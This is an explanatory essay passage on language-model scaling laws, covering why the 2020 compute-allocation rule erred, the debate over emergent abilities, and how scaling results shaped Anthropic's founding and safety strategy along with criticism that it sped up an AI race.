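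Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. The comparison with GPT-3 is loose because Chinchilla used nearly twice the compute and different text. Gopher is a much better match, though the researchers also changed the optimizer (the method for updating the parameters) and the tokenizer. They also compared the two rules directly at a smaller budget of $10^{21}$ operations, and theirs clearly did better.

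### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all runs, so a model measured partway through had not yet benefited from a falling learning rate. Hoffmann's guess was reasonable, but later experiments don't support it as the main cause.

Porian and colleagues reproduced the error and then removed it piece by piece, in over 900 training runs. Starting from a setup like the one used in 2020, they got an exponent of 0.86 on one of their two datasets. Three changes brought it down:

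- Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute of the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible token. The omission is about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest. Counting this layer lowered the exponent to 0.70.
- The warmup, an initial phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, had lasted 3,000 steps for every model. Small models needed extra data just to get through it, which made the ideal amount of data seem to grow too slowly with compute. A shorter warmup for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60.
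- With batches of half a million tokens, the smallest runs had only a few hundred steps. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size lowered the exponent to 0.52.

Adding a proper learning-rate decay at the second stage only lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final result needed no decay.

Kaplan and McCandlish had noticed the batch-size problem themselves. They used the 2018 theory of critical batch sizes to correct their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, so McCandlish's earlier work removed about 40% of the error before the rule was published.

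In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song emphasize that the 2020 study's parameter count excluded embeddings, which make up much of the network in small models. They took Chinchilla's formula, removed the embeddings from the count and simulated models in the size range of the 2020 study. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula's true exponent is about 0.5.

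The two explanations overlap, since both involve leaving out parts of the network that matter most in small models. Porian and colleagues' account is more complete. Pearce and Song tried to explain the exponent of 0.73, after the batch-size correction, and did not look at warmup. They trained models of up to 5 million parameters, while Porian's group trained models of up to 901 million.

### Why the loss forecast survived

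The loss is not very sensitive to the allocation, so a wrong allocation rule did not spoil the loss forecast. Putting GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with the corrected constants that Pearce and Song list, gives a loss of 2.01 nats. The 51-billion-parameter design gives 1.99. Both figures are rough and rely on fits to DeepMind's data, so only the difference between them means much. It is under 1% of the loss, far too small to show up as a break in the trend.

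The mistake was still expensive, because by the same formula a well-proportioned model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute. That model would also have been less than a third of the size, so much cheaper to run.

Porian and colleagues found that the long warmup and large batches made the loss of small models look too high, while the missing last layer made their compute look too low. The two errors happened to nearly cancel, so the loss curve from the flawed setup closely overlaps the one from the corrected setup.

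Hoffmann's and Porian's groups both found that the loss curve bends, and that a power law with a floor describes it better than a straight one. Henighan, Kaplan and McCandlish had already added such a floor for images in 2020, but could not find one for language.

### How developers size models now

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter remains the usual reference point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes its near-constancy to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ being nearly equal. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites work in which the optimal ratio was lower for higher-quality text.

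But many developers deliberately go far beyond this ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterward. A company that expects to answer billions of requests may prefer to train a smaller model on many more tokens per parameter. Meta's small Llama 3 8B model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, over a thousand times GPT-3's ratio.

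*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds another reason. If a system generates many answers to each question, a small model can make more attempts with the same compute, so extra training is worthwhile even when the budget covers both training and use. Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned in 2020, but only in an appendix, that a smaller model helps when the compute needed to run it matters.

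Extrapolation from small experiments is still risky. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines 24 published designs for scaling studies and finds that reliable forecasts depend on training models across a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. One design led to recommendations of 0.12 to 0.68 tokens per parameter, although none of its training runs used fewer than 7.57.

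## From predictable progress to safety concerns

McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and several others who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which they intended to focus on AI safety. They have since described their scaling results as a reason to worry about AI as well as a reason to build larger models. The fullest statement of this reasoning is Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which has no named author, and nothing in it can be identified as McCandlish's.

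### The argument from scaling to safety

The argument has five steps:

1. More compute makes models better in a predictable way.
2. Compute will keep growing. By the company's count, the compute used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider.
3. AI systems will therefore probably become much more capable within a decade, and may match or exceed people at most intellectual work.
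4. Nobody knows how to make such systems behave well reliably. A chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's, and people supervising a system more capable than themselves would be in the novice's position.
5. Safety research therefore has to start before these systems exist, and it needs access to the largest models available.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the last step. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only with large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how a safety method's performance changes with model size. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from the models themselves.

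The scaling laws support the first step well but the third much less. Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and no formula converts that reduction into an ability to do scientific research or write software. Kaplan and McCandlish also expected their laws to fail at less than three times GPT-3's compute. With compute growing tenfold a year, the largest training runs would have passed that point in about five months, so a forecast for the next decade had to rest on something besides the fitted curves.

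The third step rested partly on AI having overcome earlier obstacles. In 2019 the future founders thought that logical reasoning, long-term memory or processing images alongside text might be a "wall" that would slow or stop progress. By 2023 AI had overcome several of these obstacles. The company conceded that its whole view might still be wrong, and that working on AI might have biased its staff toward that view. Rapid progress did follow, so the third step has held up better than its support in the scaling laws would suggest.

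### Whether the worry or the scaling came first

Several of McCandlish's colleagues were concerned about AI safety before the group discovered the scaling laws. At Google, Amodei and Chris Olah, another future co-founder of Anthropic, worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that tried to connect safety, until then a rather abstract subject, to the machine learning of the day. In 2017 Amodei, Tom Brown, Paul Christiano and others published a method for training a system on people's judgments of its behavior, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

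The co-founders discuss the connection in *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation that Anthropic released. One speaker recalls that members of a safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI did the scaling work because they thought forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously. Another says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since earlier language models were too weak for the method to work.

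People who now run a safety-focused company have an obvious motive to remember things this way, but some evidence from the time supports their account. In 2019, before GPT-3 existed, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a real conversation about human values. So safety was already at least one of his reasons for scaling.

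McCandlish took part in the filmed conversation, but the published transcripts do not reliably identify the speakers. When one speaker mentions having helped to recruit "Sam", it is probably McCandlish who replies, recalling that the other speaker told him about having created "a good bubble". The remark is about how a circle of friends formed and does not reveal his views on risk. His online profile mentions work on OpenAI's safety team without dates, so it is unclear whether he was worried about AI before he studied scaling.

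The results seem to have changed the group's sense of urgency. Since the discovery of the scaling laws, many at Anthropic had believed that very rapid progress was likely. In Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, a longer transcript of the same conversation, a former physics professor, evidently Kaplan, recalls becoming convinced that AI's impact was on a very steep path. Amodei's confidence came instead from GPT-2 in 2019, as he and Midha discuss in the interview *Improving AI* (2023). Given five English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 translated a sixth terribly, but nobody had trained it to translate, and Amodei saw no reason why scaling would not improve it.

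The results also affected strategy. According to the 2023 essay, the future founders led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". This is more direct evidence that the laws influenced the decision than anything in the GPT-3 paper, but it is a company's account of its own founders, written three years later, and "in part" leaves unclear how much the results mattered.

Amodei had also come to believe that safety research works best when AI helps with it. Powerful models can judge other models' answers or help explain what goes on inside weaker ones. He thought theorists who worked on safety separately from AI development had not been very successful. If he is right, waiting for safety research to catch up before building stronger models would not work well, because the research depends on those models.

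### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The scaling results also gave the group a more technical worry. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to the way an economy's steady growth doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. McCandlish co-led that study, which came out months before the GPT-3 paper.

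Arithmetic soon provided an example of an ability that rose sharply with model size. OpenAI's researchers tested models on ten kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind, and counted only exact answers as correct. With worked examples in the prompt, models below 6 billion parameters solved under 1% of three-digit additions. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 8%, and the full GPT-3 solved 80%. GPT-3 also solved every two-digit addition, but only about a quarter of four-digit additions and a tenth of five-digit ones.

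GPT-3 had probably not memorized the answers. The researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Nobody had set out to teach it arithmetic, and tests of the smaller models alone would have given little reason to expect this ability.

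Two years later, the group made this contrast the subject of an Anthropic paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022). The paper argues that developers can forecast a model's general performance but not its particular abilities. McCandlish and the other six Anthropic co-founders are among its 30 authors.

Their explanation is that any one task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts. The total loss is a weighted average,

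$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on one kind of text and $w_i$ is that kind's share of all tokens. Suppose that arithmetic accounts for one token in 100,000. If the model suddenly masters it and the loss on those tokens falls by 5 nats, the total loss falls by 0.00005 nats, which nobody would notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than single days.

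Their other examples are weaker than the arithmetic. On the MMLU exam questions, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. But that version is more than 45 times larger, so the improvement could have been gradual. In a family of Google models, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled to 138 billion, which is a sizable gain but not an abrupt one.

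Developers may also not think to test for an ability. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, asked language models to predict whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, although they believe nobody should use such models for this task. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, although nobody had intended to give the models this harmful ability.

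### Are the jumps real?

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it gets a three-digit answer entirely right with probability $p^3$. An accuracy of 1% on whole answers corresponds to 22% on single digits, 8% to 43%, and 80% to 93%. Accuracy on single digits may therefore have risen steadily with size among GPT-3's smaller relatives while their scores on whole answers stayed near zero. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic by models of the GPT-3 family with a measure that gives partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother.

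This explains the shape of the curve well, but it only partly answers the safety concern. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and software written for an attack has to run. A model that gets most of the lines right may therefore be harmless until it gets all of them right. Partial credit could give researchers early warning, but only if they already know which ability to track.

Forecasts for single tasks have also remained unreliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The difficulty that Kaplan and McCandlish pointed out in 2020 therefore seems real, even though Schaeffer's group appears to have shown that some of the jumps were artifacts.

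### Leaving OpenAI

The departing researchers have given several reasons for leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. A later Fortune profile adds that Anthropic's founders worried, among other things, that OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei has also cited differences of "vision and approach" and doubts about whether OpenAI was developing AI responsibly.

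Other accounts are less critical of OpenAI. In the public notes page *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes Amodei describing a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety. The group had been making this bet inside a larger organization and wanted a company that made all its strategic decisions with it in mind. Amodei's sister Daniela, another co-founder, told a Stanford Graduate School of Business audience (2026) that they were "running towards something versus running away from something".

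These accounts are compatible, since people can want their own organization and also distrust the one they work for. But they all come from people who left OpenAI, and the founders' reasons for stressing one motive or the other may have changed as Anthropic became OpenAI's competitor.

The Coconote transcript is more revealing because some speakers admit to doubts. One did not want to leave, was unsure that another AI company would be good for the world, and argued for a long time that they should start a nonprofit for safety research instead. Another says that after GPT-3 and the scaling laws "we could see it in front of us in 2020", and that without a joint effort soon they would reach a point of no return. The scaling results are therefore part of the founders' explanation for the timing. McCandlish has given no public explanation that is clearly his own.

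He later served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, until Kaplan took over in October 2024. The policy set capability thresholds at which the company had to test models for dangerous abilities and strengthen its safety and security measures before going further. One co-founder in the transcript names "Sam" among the people behind the policy's principles. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause.

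### Did the work speed up the race?

Critics object that the group helped create the danger it warned about. If companies racing each other are likely to neglect safety, publishing the scaling laws was a mistake, because every competitor could learn from them that larger models would reliably be better and roughly how to divide a budget between model size and data. GPT-3 then showed at full scale that larger models were better. The group also did more than go along with OpenAI's plans. According to Hao, Amodei argued for scaling as fast as possible and wanted to use all 10,000 processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. He hoped to gain a lead and use it to make the models safe before release.

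Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from a paper that McCandlish co-authored. In it, Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models, because a company can work out in advance what an improvement will cost and compare that with what it might earn. Their timeline of language models with 100 billion parameters or more shows a burst of announcements about a year after GPT-3, from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia; Huawei, Baidu and Inspur in China; Naver in South Korea; and AI21 Labs in Israel. They attribute the burst to economic incentives and prestige. The timing also suggests that any lead in size GPT-3 gave OpenAI lasted only about a year.

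The group replies that others would have scaled up their models anyway. This argument has some merit, since the basic finding would probably not have stayed hidden for long. Compute for the largest models was growing fast before anyone at OpenAI fitted a scaling law. Hestness's group had published power laws in 2017, and a language model with 17 billion parameters existed before GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues also note that another group's paper with similar predictions appeared just after they had finished their own.

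Hao concludes, however, that no other company was ready to spend so much on scaling before ChatGPT, even with evidence that it worked. She reports that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models, but that Google's leaders resisted a plan to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Meta's leadership also turned down researchers who asked for more resources. If she is right, OpenAI's early bet was unusual, which weakens the claim of inevitability.

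The same reporting partly clears McCandlish and his colleagues of blame. If ChatGPT changed most executives' minds and GPT-3 had not, the more damaging step was ChatGPT's release, nearly two years after the group had left OpenAI. But their earlier work still contributed to ChatGPT, which grew out of the GPT-3 line of models and relied on RLHF, a technique Amodei had helped invent.

Anthropic's later decisions count against the strongest form of the reply. By 2023 Anthropic generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public. Tech Newsday reports that Amodei told an interviewer the world "probably" gained a few months from the delay. If one company's restraint can slow progress by a few months, then publishing the scaling laws and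 GPT-3 could have sped it up by at least as much. Nobody has measured the effect, and estimates depend almost entirely on how soon one thinks Google or another company would have made the same bet.

The founders also argue that competing lets them improve how other AI companies behave. They hope a successful company with strict safety rules will push competitors to adopt similar ones, which they call a "race to the top". In the Coconote transcript, they point out that the other leading AI companies had policies like theirs within months. This is real influence, but adopting a written policy is much easier than following it, and Anthropic has since weakened its own.

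Safety researchers could also study large models without founding a company that competes to build them. Ganguli and colleagues themselves proposed giving academics and governments the computing power to examine such models, and noted that this would cost far less than the largest physics projects. But arranging this would have been slow, and in 2020 the group thought it had little time.

The criticism has since come from inside Anthropic too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, had resigned, saying "Neither company is acting responsibly". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race".
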